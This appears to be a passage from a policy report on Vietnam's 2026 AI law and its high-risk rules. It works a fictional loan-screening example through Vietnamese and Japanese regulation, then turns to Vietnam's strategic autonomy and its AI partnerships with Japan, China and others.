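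The groups' best point is that a company that launched a system in February 2026 has at least a year to comply, while one that launched the same system in March has to comply at once. They asked for 18 to 24 months for new systems, counted from the day the law took effect, and for no fines on a first offence during that time. Giving every company a year would have been easier to defend than giving extra time only to those that launched earlier.

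They also wanted general-purpose models kept out of the high-risk tier unless someone uses them for a high-risk task. As far as the press account shows, the final list roughly does this, since its entries describe specific uses. The groups preferred invisible labels to visible ones, arguing that people stop noticing banners. People do stop noticing many warnings, but an invisible label does not help someone watching a forged video of a relative. The groups represent the companies that would bear the costs, and they gave no estimate of those costs.

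Small Vietnamese firms may find the paperwork harder than large American firms do. Article 25 promises small firms free template dossiers, self-assessment tools, training and help with the cost of conformity assessments. If they receive this help, it will matter more to a ten-person company than another change to the labelling rules.

Lawyers have complained more about uncertainty than strictness. Baker McKenzie (2026) found many terms similar to those in the European Union's AI Act, but also discrepancies and vague points that the government still had to clarify. Decree 142 and the list have since clarified some of these points.

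### Can the government enforce it?

The system depends on a portal for providers' notices and incident reports, but the portal had not opened by 5 June 2026, three months after the law took effect, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The government had not announced another formal way to submit them, so providers could not fully comply with the law.

Enforcement also requires people who can judge the quality of a dossier. J-AISI has struggled to recruit such specialists, and Vietnam has to find them for MOST, the other ministries, the provinces and the assessment bodies at the same time. The law reduces the workload by letting most providers classify their own systems and by focusing routine inspections on the high-risk tier, but inspectors will still have to understand driverless vehicles, surgical robots and credit decisions.

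Fines are unlikely to worry the largest developers if they stay near the Decree 401 level of about US$8,000. The power to suspend a system is a much stronger threat, because a company could lose access to a market of about 100 million people. Officials can use that power against a dangerous surgical robot or against a chatbot whose answers they find inconvenient, and it takes far less technical skill to identify the chatbot.

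## One AI system under both countries' rules

Suppose a Vietnamese company builds software that screens loan applications and sells it to a bank in Hanoi and a bank in Osaka. Both banks switch it on in January 2027. The software reads an applicant's income, debts and payment history, estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and recommends a loan or a refusal. Each bank can also let it decide alone. (This is an illustration. The company, the banks and their mistakes are fictional, but the rules are real.)

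Lending suits the comparison because Vietnam regulates it in unusual detail. The State Bank of Vietnam, the country's central bank, issued Circular 53 on AI in banking, which took effect on 15 November 2026. Vietnamese banks also already use AI in lending. Hoàng Minh Tiến of the State Bank said in Viet Nam News' *Banking sector takes measures to ensure safety in AI era* that AI scores borrowers and helps recommend credit limits, which helps staff make decisions.

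The Hiroshima Code probably does not apply to the software, because the G7 wrote it for developers of advanced AI systems, and a program that predicts repayment from a table of past loans is not such a system. If the company used a large language model to read payslips, the Code would cover that model's developer. The Guiding Principles cover the company and both banks, but they only state aims.

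### Classification

The Vietnamese company has to classify its software before anyone uses it. The prime minister's list of high-risk systems, Decision 33, includes AI that automates decisions to grant credit, according to Thuy Dung's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Many systems on the list count as high-risk only when nobody meaningfully reviews the AI's output, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Under Circular 53, automatic lending decisions are high-risk from 50 million dong (about US$1,900), according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026).

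The same software can therefore fall into the highest or lowest risk tier, depending on a setting. If it approves a loan of 60 million dong on its own, it is high-risk. If it only advises a loan officer, it is probably low-risk, because the officer knows that the advice comes from AI, and the company would not have to notify MOST. If the Hanoi bank later switched on automatic approval, the bank would have to work with the company to reclassify the software.

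According to Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, Decree 142 makes the provider legally responsible for an accurate classification. But the customer controls the setting, so a careful provider would write the permitted settings into its contract or sell a version that cannot decide alone.

The State Bank's threshold also has a weakness, because it measures the size of one loan and not how many people an error could reach. MLex reported that scale of impact remains the main criterion for classification under Decree 142. Yet a bank could let the software decide alone on every loan up to 49 million dong. Two thousand such loans would total 98 billion dong, or about US$3.7 million, and many of the borrowers would have little money to fall back on. It is also unclear whether the rule covers software that automatically refuses some applicants and passes the rest to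 an officer, since the list refers to granting credit, although refusal is the decision that harms applicants.

Japan has no risk tiers, and the company has nobody to notify. The Osaka bank decides for itself how much care the software needs.

### Documentation

If the Hanoi bank lets the software decide alone, as we assume from here on, the high-risk rules apply. The company must write a classification dossier, notify MOST, keep technical records and logs, and complete a conformity assessment. Decision 33 determines whether an outside body must do the assessment, as China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* describes.

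The company must repeat the assessment whenever the software changes significantly. Lenders often retrain such models as the economy changes. If officials treated retraining as a significant change, a company that retrained every three months would need four assessments a year. That would give it a reason to keep using an outdated model.

Under the law's text, published by VGP, a provider's duty to explain its system does not cover source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. But inspectors investigating a violation or an accident can demand logs and training data.

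The Hanoi bank has its own requirements to meet. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the State Bank's draft of Circular 53 required banks to complete security tests and an impact assessment before using high-risk AI, and to set objective measures of readiness, such as accuracy. Banks also remained fully responsible for AI they bought from others. These details may have changed in the final text.

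Tilleke & Gibbins report that systems launched within six months of 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to meet the high-risk duties. Circular 53 sets the same deadline, but only for systems that were running before 15 November 2026. Software that starts in January 2027 therefore seems to have about two months to comply under the rules Tilleke & Gibbins describe, but no grace period under Circular 53.

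In Japan the company files nothing, and the government's business guidelines only recommend keeping records. Two older laws bind the Osaka bank. Banking law requires it to supervise the firms it outsources work to. If it sends applicants' data to Vietnam, privacy law generally requires it to get their consent or make sure that the company protects the data to a Japanese standard. The bank could easily ask for the Vietnamese dossier as a condition of buying the system, which would turn Japan's recommendation to keep records into a contractual duty.

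### Testing for error and bias

Ordinary banking software is fairly easy to check. In *Ứng dụng AI trong cho vay cần quy định chuyên biệt* (Trần, 2026), a lawyer gives the example of a bank that values land at 70% of its market price and lends up to 70% of that value. The maximum loan is therefore 49% of the market price, and anyone can repeat the calculation. An AI model learns its own patterns from data, so the bank has to check both the model and its results.

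An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the company tests its software on 10,000 past borrowers who all repaid, of whom 9,000 had salaries and 1,000 were market traders paid mostly in cash. The software would have refused 720 of the salaried borrowers (8%) and 200 of the traders (20%). The overall rate of wrongful refusals is 9.2%, close to the rate for salaried borrowers, even though traders are two and a half times as likely to be refused.

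The testers also have to decide what fairness means. Suppose 95% of salaried applicants and 85% of traders would repay, and an improved version of the system approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't in each group. It makes mistakes at the same rates for both groups, but it approves 87% of salaried applicants and 81% of traders. This version would satisfy a regulator who wanted equal error rates but not one who wanted equal approval rates.

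Neither country has published a passing score for such a test. Vietnam's AI law covers data quality and fairness only in general terms. The draft circular went further, according to Baker McKenzie, by directing banks to look for bias based on gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, and social or economic disadvantage. The traders might count as socially or economically disadvantaged. Japan's guidelines recommend checking for unfair bias. Japan has no general law against discrimination in lending, but it does prohibit businesses from discriminating against disabled people.

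J-AISI's free tool would be of limited use here because the institute designed its evaluation guide mainly for systems built on language models. Passing a test in Hanoi would also be weak evidence that the software works well in Osaka, where it might misjudge foreign residents with short credit histories. A test on Vietnamese market traders would not reveal that problem.

The company could first try the software under supervision. *State Bank of Vietnam's regional branch is allowed to decide*, by Thạch Lam, reports that the State Bank's sandbox covers credit scoring. The sandbox has its own decree, so the company should ask beforehand whether results from the sandbox would count towards the conformity assessment.

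### Human review

A 2016 circular requires Vietnamese banks to divide responsibility between those who appraise a loan and those who approve it, so that no one person's mistake or dishonesty goes unchecked. If AI software does both jobs, both stages depend on the same model. Trần argues that banks therefore need separate rules on how AI and lending staff work together, and calls an officer's responsibility for the AI's result one of the more complicated legal questions.

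Under Circular 53, supervisors must have the authority and skill to override, adjust or suspend the software's decisions and must be able to trigger an emergency stop, according to VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026). If a customer complains about an automated decision, a person must review it, and that review settles the complaint.

An executive at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people there still check loan approvals. If other banks do the same, few lending systems are high-risk today. The rules also give banks a reason to keep human checks in place, even if only as a formality. An officer who signs off 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably agree with nearly all of them. Whether a lending system counts as high-risk therefore depends largely on what inspectors accept as meaningful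 review. They could start by asking how often officers disagree with the software, since almost no disagreement would mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking it.

Japan's guidelines recommend that companies consider bringing in human judgement at suitable points, and warn that people tend to trust machines too readily. The Osaka bank may well follow this advice, but a refused applicant cannot use the guidelines to demand a review.

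### Notice to applicants

The Hanoi bank must tell customers when they are dealing with AI and explain automated decisions, according to Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026). The draft circular called for explanations to give the "key factors" behind a decision. A trader might find it more useful to learn that the software detected no regular income in her account than that her score was too low, because she could then bring her sales records.

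The Japanese guidelines are similar on this point, recommending that an organisation using AI to help assess people tell them so and answer their questions. The two applicants might therefore receive almost the same letter. If the banks sent no letter, only the applicant in Hanoi could complain to a regulator that her bank had broken an AI rule.

### A serious fault

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the Hanoi bank discovers that an update has made the software read monthly income as yearly income. The software has wrongly refused 3,000 people over the previous week.

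The bank should stop the software and go back to manual processing. It may also have to report the fault under the AI law, but officials could disagree about whether wrongly refused loans are a serious incident. If they are, the bank's first report is due by Thursday morning for an urgent incident, or by the following Monday otherwise. The draft circular separately required banks to report serious AI incidents to the State Bank within 24 hours, which would mean Tuesday morning. If the final version kept that rule, the bank would have to file both reports.

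The Hanoi bank must also deal with claims for compensation. Under Circular 53, it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software's autonomy or a supplier's results, Tuoi Tre News reported. It could try to recover any compensation it pays from the company. The refused applicants would still have to show how much the refusal cost them, which is hard when the loss comes from a season's stock that a trader never bought.

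The Osaka bank may have installed the same update. Japan has no general duty to report AI incidents, but its financial regulator expects banks to report serious system failures promptly. Vietnam's reporting rules do not cover warning a foreign customer. Unless the sales contract requires a warning, the Osaka bank could keep refusing good borrowers after the problem is fixed in Hanoi.

| Step | Vietnam | Japan | Hiroshima Code, if it applied |
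|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | High-risk if it decides alone on 50 million dong or more | No tiers | No tiers |
| Documentation | Dossier, notice to MOST, conformity assessment | Records recommended | Public report on major releases |
| Error and bias | Assessment required, no pass mark | Checks recommended, no pass mark | Tests recommended, no pass mark |
| Human review | Staff must be able to override; review of complaints | Recommended | No specific action |
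| Notice to applicants | Required | Recommended | No specific action |
| Serious fault | Deadlines for reporting | No general AI duty, but banking supervision applies | Share information, no deadline |

### What the two countries could share

A common incident form would be the easiest improvement. Companies could use it to state which version of the software failed, when, how many people it affected, what they have done and who else uses the same version. The last item matters most, because officials in Hanoi would learn about the bank in Osaka from it. MIC and MOST could publish the form without changing any law, but it would not align the deadlines. Companies would use it voluntarily in Japan, and in Vietnam they could attach it to their official report.

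A shared test method would save only some of the work, because the company would still have to test on data from each country. But Vietnam and Japan could agree on how to count wrongful refusals, which groups to compare, how large a sample to use and how to present the results. The Osaka bank could then read a Hanoi test report and know what its own report should contain. Each government could still decide for itself how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

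Mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's assessments, is harder because Japan has no compulsory assessment for Vietnam to recognise. MOST could in principle still recognise a Japanese laboratory unilaterally, which would help Japanese suppliers in particular. Article 32 of Vietnam's AI law encourages international cooperation on recognising assessment results, and the law does not say that an assessment body must be Vietnamese. The Osaka bank is already free to accept a Vietnamese certificate if it trusts the body that issued it. The certification scheme on which J-AISI plans to advise could eventually give the two governments a basis for mutual recognition.

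Some differences would remain whatever the testers agreed. Japan would need new binding rules to give the Osaka applicant a right to human review, make the company assess its software before selling it there, or settle in advance who pays for a failure. Vietnam would have to amend its own rules to close the gap below 50 million dong. Japan has more reason to copy the right to a review than the whole Vietnamese system, because reviews help people who have been misjudged and cost a bank little if its software is good.

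### Existing mappings and ISO/IEC 42001

A mapping sets two frameworks side by side and shows which parts match. In 2024 J-AISI and the American standards agency NIST published one comparing Japan's business guidelines with NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and MIC is now comparing the Hiroshima Code with ASEAN's guide. No mapping between Vietnam's AI law and Japan's guidelines has been found. The two ministries could produce one cheaply, and it would be most useful if it marked which items are compulsory in each country.

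The loan company could also use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, and regularly checks whether its procedures work. Much of this paperwork would be useful in both countries. An outside auditor can certify the company, and the Osaka bank might accept the certificate as evidence that its supplier is well organised.

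But the auditor certifies the company's way of working. A certified company could follow every procedure, record that its software wrongly refuses 20% of reliable traders, and decide that the risk is acceptable, because the standard sets no limit on such errors. Vietnam's conformity assessment applies to a particular system, so the certificate could support the assessment but should not replace it. index.vn notes that Decree 142 classifies whole AI systems and covers a model only as part of one, so a certificate from the underlying model's supplier would not be enough either.

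### What the workshop speakers presented

Two Vietnamese companies and a ministry gave talks in Quang Ninh on subjects close to this example. Tuoi Tre News described each talk in a sentence or less. No slides, test results or case studies from the talks have appeared, so the public has descriptions of what the speakers offer or plan but no evidence of how well any of it works.

FPT discussed the move from AI governance frameworks to "enterprise AI operating systems". The term has no settled meaning. It could describe software that enforces a company's rules, for instance by blocking the faulty loan update until someone had tested it on real incomes, or it could equally be a new name for a bundle of products. FPT has both Japanese and Vietnamese clients, so it has probably already had to meet expectations in both countries. An example of a release that FPT's own procedures had stopped would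 be more convincing than another framework.

VNPT AI, part of the state-owned telecommunications group VNPT, described its experience of building and running trusted AI infrastructure, platforms and services. For a bank, trusted infrastructure should mean that outsiders cannot reach applicants' data, the system stays available and nobody can alter the logs undetected. Infrastructure can meet all these conditions while the model running on it rejects reliable traders, so a buyer would need separate evidence about the infrastructure and about each system that runs on it.

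The justice ministry presented plans for national big data infrastructure and for an "autonomous, trustworthy legal AI ecosystem". Legal AI can give answers based on outdated law. For example, a bank employee who asks about automated lending might get a confident answer based on the 2016 circular, with no mention of Circular 53. A simple test is for lawyers to write questions whose answers have recently changed and count how often the system gives the old answer.

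A legal assistant would probably not be high-risk, because the only judicial entry in Decision 33 concerns biometric identification. But Article 27 of the AI law requires state agencies to write an impact assessment for any AI system that significantly affects human rights, social equality or the public interest, and to publish it except for secrets and personal data. A system that told officials or citizens what the law is would seem to need one. The ministry could include the results of the outdated-answer test in that assessment, and lawyers outside the government could then repeat the test.

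## Self-reliance and reliance on partners

The loan software could pass every check in Hanoi and Osaka and still depend on a foreign cloud company to run. At the workshop in Quang Ninh, Dang Chien Cong of MOST's digital technology institute discussed strategic autonomy for a country whose AI industry stays open to the rest of the world, and linked it to the national AI strategy, according to a single sentence in Tuoi Tre News. Nobody has published the talk, so the strategy is the best available guide to what he meant.

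### What strategic autonomy means

Strategic autonomy is the ability to choose without depending on one foreign supplier or power. It differs from self-sufficiency, which requires a country to make everything at home. A country that imports all its AI chips can still be autonomous if it could switch to another seller without excessive expense or disruption.

Autonomy also differs from neutrality, which means not taking sides. Switzerland is neutral but buys its AI chips from much the same companies as other countries do. An autonomous country may take sides, as long as it could have decided otherwise.

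People in Vietnam's technology industry often use a more demanding term, "sovereign AI". Báo Đầu tư's *AI có chủ quyền* (2026) defines it as control of the whole chain, including computing, data, models, engineers and the ability to run and develop the technology. Taken literally, this means self-sufficiency, which no country has. Even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands for its best chips.

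Vietnam's leaders seem to want a form of self-reliance that includes working with partners. On 6 September Prime Minister Le Minh Hung told a forum in Hue that Vietnam and Japan should be partners in "strategic self-reliance", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam, Japan should shift from cooperation to co-creation* (2026). He added that Vietnam wanted to do joint research and create high-value products, not just receive Japanese technology.

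### The national strategy

Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the National AI Strategy to 2030, with a vision to 2045, on 28 August 2026. It took effect the same day, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á* (2026). The government wants Vietnam to be among Southeast Asia's top three countries in AI research and development by 2030, and among Asia's top ten by 2045.

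*Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (Kim Loan, 2026) lists the main targets for 2030 as at least eight Vietnamese-language models, five shared national platforms and ten Vietnamese brands that can compete abroad. MOST expects AI exports of about US$5 billion and an AI economy worth around 6% of GDP, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (Việt Nam News, 2026). Vietnamese companies are meant to play the main role in meeting these goals, and safe and trustworthy governance is one of the strategy's nine pillars.

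None of these targets measures dependence. A company could adapt a foreign model and train it on American chips in a rented data centre, and it would still count as one of the eight. A better measure of autonomy would be how long public services could keep running if their largest foreign supplier stopped serving them.

Some of Vietnam's AI targets could make it more dependent on foreign systems for a while. By 2030, the government wants AI to support every online public service and help process every administrative file, and it wants every official to use AI weekly. If Vietnam uses foreign systems to meet these targets, an interruption in service would be much more damaging than it would be today.

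The government's response is partly to buy Vietnamese AI products. On 25 November Dung told the heads of ministries and provinces to take personal charge of carrying out the strategy, put shared platforms first and use the state's role to promote Vietnamese AI products, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Triển khai đồng bộ Khung kiến trúc quốc gia số* (2026). Government purchases can give a young company the income it needs to improve. But a hospital tied to one Vietnamese supplier has no more choice than one tied to an American supplier, so the ministries would need to keep several suppliers in business and make sure customers can move their data between them.

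### Six kinds of dependence

Vietnam is trying to build models, computing infrastructure, data and talent at the same time, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026). Việt Nam News' *Urgent need to build sovereign AI in digital era* (2026) reports that experts at a July seminar in Ho Chi Minh City gave a similar list of what the country must master. This section treats chips separately from data centres and adds rules to the list, because Vietnam's position is very different in each.

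**Chips** are the hardest dependence to reduce. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. There is no official figure for Nvidia's share of Vietnam's AI computing, but US export controls could limit Vietnam's access to these chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Vietnam, but exempted Japan and some other allies. It withdrew the rule in May, before the caps applied.

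Japan cannot replace Nvidia, since Japanese developers buy from Nvidia too. Japan's strengths are in research and in the materials and machines for making chips. A Vietnam–Japan meeting in September covered chip design, materials, packaging and testing, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam, Japan promote cooperation in semiconductor sector* (2026). Cooperation in these areas could give Vietnam a larger place in the industry within a decade or so, but it will not produce a substitute for Nvidia's chips by 2030. Nvidia also uses self-reliance as a selling point. Thanh Niên's *NVIDIA và bài toán năng lực AI quốc gia* (2026), apparently a paid article, promotes AI built for a particular nation as a way to become technologically self-reliant.

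**Data centres** depend more on Vietnam's own decisions. Experts quoted in Đại Đoàn Kết's *Muốn làm chủ AI, phải làm chủ hạ tầng* (2026) pointed to electricity supply and transmission lines as well as computing power, and advised Vietnam to master the strategic components gradually. FPT has already built AI data centres in both Vietnam and Japan, using Nvidia's chips. Japan's May offer of computing resources could help Vietnamese researchers sooner than a new power line would, but another government can regulate the machines they would be using, so the offer is most useful as a second source of computing power.

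**Models** come mainly from the United States and China. American companies make the best models that customers use online, and Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download. An American company can switch off an online model at any time. A Vietnamese company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if relations with China worsen, although it may not get the next version. Vietnam has chosen to build up its own technology, data and infrastructure instead of chasing the world's largest models, according to Báo Đầu tư's *Định hình lối đi riêng trong cuộc đua AI* (2026). Joint work with Japan on Vietnamese-language models fits that choice. Japanese developers have experience building models for a language with far less online text than English, but they do not lead the field either.

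Vietnam depends least on others for **data**, because its people and institutions produce the Vietnamese text, medical images and public records that developers need, although much of what Vietnamese people write online sits on American platforms. The government approved a National Data Strategy in July and wants it to support at least 150 Vietnamese AI products and 1,000 specialist companies, according to Việt Nam News' *National Data Strategy approved to drive AI, digital economy development* (2026). Japan has little Vietnamese data to offer, but it can share methods for testing how well a model works in different languages.

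**Skilled people** are scarce in both countries. On 11 August Vietnam approved a programme for training AI workers to 2030, partly to increase technological self-reliance, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026). Japan can train doctoral students and fund joint research, and its promises to Vietnam are most detailed in these areas. But Vietnamese graduates who take jobs in Japan add to Japan's workforce rather than Vietnam's, at least for a time.

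**Rules** are a fairly small problem for self-reliance because Vietnam has had its own binding AI law since March, although its lawmakers borrowed ideas from abroad. On 28 August, nearly six months after the law took effect, MOST launched the national AI portal, where companies can file their notices. Officials and assessors still need methods for testing systems. J-AISI has published guides and a free tool that they could adapt, and doing so would create almost no dependence because published methods can't be taken back.

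Japan's help is therefore most useful for people, language models and testing, and least useful for chips, where Vietnam has the fewest alternatives.

### Why Japan wants to help

Japan's foreign ministry explains the cooperation through the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", a policy that former prime minister Abe Shinzo introduced about ten years ago to promote open sea lanes, trade and the rule of law. Takaichi announced an updated version in Hanoi in May 2026. According to Việt Nam News' *Top Vietnamese leader's visit to elevate Việt Nam–Japan ties to new heights* (2026), Foreign Minister Motegi Toshimitsu said one of its pillars is countries' capacity to "freely determine our own futures". That is close to a definition of strategic autonomy. He listed AI with supply chains, critical minerals, semiconductors and space among the fields where Japan wanted to do more with Vietnam.

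Supply chains are the most concrete of these reasons. At a briefing in May, the ministry's spokesperson, Sakata Natsuko, cited dialysis tubes and blood collection needles, which factories in Vietnam make from imported oil products. A disruption to Vietnam's oil supply could leave patients without them. Việt Nam News' *Japan, Việt Nam chart new strategic frontiers in AI, energy and security* (2026) also reported Japan's interest in Vietnam's large reserves of critical minerals, though the two countries had not yet defined any projects. Japan has worried about such supplies since 2010, when China restricted rare earth exports.

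Sakata said that joint work on Vietnamese-language models could help Japan's competitiveness as well as Vietnam's ambitions. That makes the offer more credible, since a government is more likely to keep paying for something that benefits its own companies.

Japan also wants workers. About 680,000 Vietnamese people live there, in all kinds of jobs. In 2019 Japan's economy ministry estimated that the country could be short of up to 790,000 IT workers by 2030. That estimate predates AI systems that write most of a company's code, so the real shortage may be smaller. But Japanese companies still need people who can design and check software.

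The two governments' interests only partly match on this point. In Hue, Hung asked Japanese businesses not to treat Vietnam merely as a market or a production base, and he asked for research and development centres. Japanese employers gain the most if engineers move to Japan, whereas both countries would benefit if the same engineers worked at a Japanese research laboratory in Hanoi. The number of research and development centres would be a fair test of whether Japan accepts Hung's argument.

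### Vietnam's other partners

Six weeks before the workshop in Quang Ninh, Vietnam made a similar offer to China. On 17 September MOST's deputy minister, Hoang Minh, attended a meeting of Chinese officials and representatives of all 11 ASEAN members in Nanning, in southern China. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026) reported his proposals:

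1. more policy dialogue and sharing of experience in governing AI, so that the region's different approaches become more compatible
2. joint research, testing and assessment in AI safety, including shared methods for assessing risk and experience with technical standards
3. training and exchanges of experts, to narrow the gaps in AI skills.

The second proposal is more specific about safety than anything Vietnam and Japan have published together. Minh's conditions were that the work should take account of language, culture and "data sovereignty" (a country's control over its own data), and that cooperation should respect each country's sovereignty and laws. These are only proposals, and the report does not mention a Chinese reply, a budget or a date.

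Vietnam has also kept up contacts beyond Japan. Vietnam Investment Review reported that experts, officials and businesses from several regions discussed AI capabilities at the same conference, two days before the Japanese workshop.

Much of Vietnam's AI cooperation with the United States takes place through companies. In December 2024 the Vietnamese government signed an agreement with Nvidia to set up an AI research centre and an AI data centre in Vietnam. The agreement brings investment and expertise, but it also ties Vietnam more closely to the supplier it would find hardest to replace. American business groups have also lobbied on Vietnam's AI law, which gives them influence over Vietnamese rules independent of any agreement between the two governments.

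South Korea's Samsung is a major investor in Vietnam and has a research centre in Hanoi, and the South Korean government helped set up a Vietnam–Korea science institute near the city. Vietnam's lawmakers also used South Korea's AI law as one of their models when writing rules for high-risk AI systems. No 2026 agreement on AI safety between Vietnam and either the United States or South Korea has been found.

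### Is Vietnam choosing Japan's model?

There is some evidence that Vietnam looks to Japan as a partner on AI. Vietnam belongs to the Friends Group, and its science minister compared the law's measures to promote AI with Japan's. In Hue, Hung asked Japan to help Vietnam strengthen its ability to make policy and govern in new fields, including AI. In a speech to Japan's parliament on 9 November, To Lam supported the updated Indo-Pacific policy and called Japan's role in science and technology crucial, according to Jiji Press' *Vietnam Leader Seeks Deeper AI, Chip Cooperation with Japan* (2026).

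Vietnam is borrowing Japanese methods and asking for Japanese training, but it rejected the central feature of Japan's model, its reliance on advice. Vietnam's law imposes binding duties instead. Lawmakers passed it ten months before the workshop, so the workshop cannot have shaped it.

The other reading, that Vietnam is keeping its options open with several partners, fits more of the evidence. Vietnam offered China policy dialogue, safety testing and training within weeks of discussing similar subjects with Japan. It also gives Japan, China, South Korea and the United States the same top diplomatic rank, or a close variant of it. In its strategy, the government says it will develop AI programmes with "developed countries and international organizations". Read literally, that excludes China, which calls itself a developing country, but Minh was in Nanning, China, twenty days after Dung signed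 the strategy.

Almost any new partnership would seem to confirm the reading that Vietnam is keeping its options open, so new partnerships are weak evidence for it. A better test is whether Vietnam avoids exclusive promises, such as an agreement to use only one country's testing standards. It has made none in public so far, and making one to either Japan or China would count strongly against the reading.

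Vietnam keeps its options open, but it is not neutral and does not treat its partners equally. China has long criticised the Indo-Pacific policy as an attempt to contain it, so Lam's support for the policy in Tokyo may have strained relations with Beijing. Named universities and a prime minister's promise back Vietnam's AI research and training plans with Japan, while its safety proposals to China remain proposals. Đại Đoàn Kết's *Ba cam kết phát triển AI* (2026) reported Quan's remark at Digital Week that AI is changing how countries compete and cooperate, and Vietnam seems to be choosing its partners subject by subject.

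### Rules that the G7 wrote

Vietnam did not help write the Hiroshima texts, which were drafted by seven richer countries. A government that wants to make its own choices has some reason to be wary of such principles, especially when they refer to "democratic values". The texts are voluntary, so Vietnam can ignore any part it dislikes, but its exporters may have less freedom. If large Japanese customers start to ask every supplier for a Hiroshima-style report, a Vietnamese company will have to produce one or lose the sale, even though its government had no say in the questions.

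A common argument for shared rules is that they give small producers more choice. For example, a Vietnamese company with ten employees might want to sell the same product in four countries, each of which requires its own safety file. If each file takes three months to prepare, the company needs a year. If two-thirds of each file were the same everywhere, it would need three months for the first country and one month for each of the others, or six months in total. It could then enter more markets and would depend less on any one of them.

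Common rules also benefit buyers and can increase their autonomy. If suppliers from Tokyo, Seoul and Paris all describe their tests in the same way, a bank in Hanoi can compare them more easily and replace one without restarting its checks from the beginning.

The reply works for software, but only if the rules are widely shared and Vietnamese companies can use them. China was not among the members that MIC named in 2025, so the Hiroshima texts may do little to help a Vietnamese company sell there. Vietnamese companies may also be ineligible to publish a report through the OECD. Common rules cannot create another chip supplier like Nvidia, so Vietnam would still have very few sellers to choose from.

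Vietnam could reduce the tension by helping to write the next version. It could ask the OECD to accept reports from companies in every Friends Group country, or offer Vietnamese-language tests that other members could use. Japan started the Process and wants more countries to take part, so it has good reason to support both ideas.
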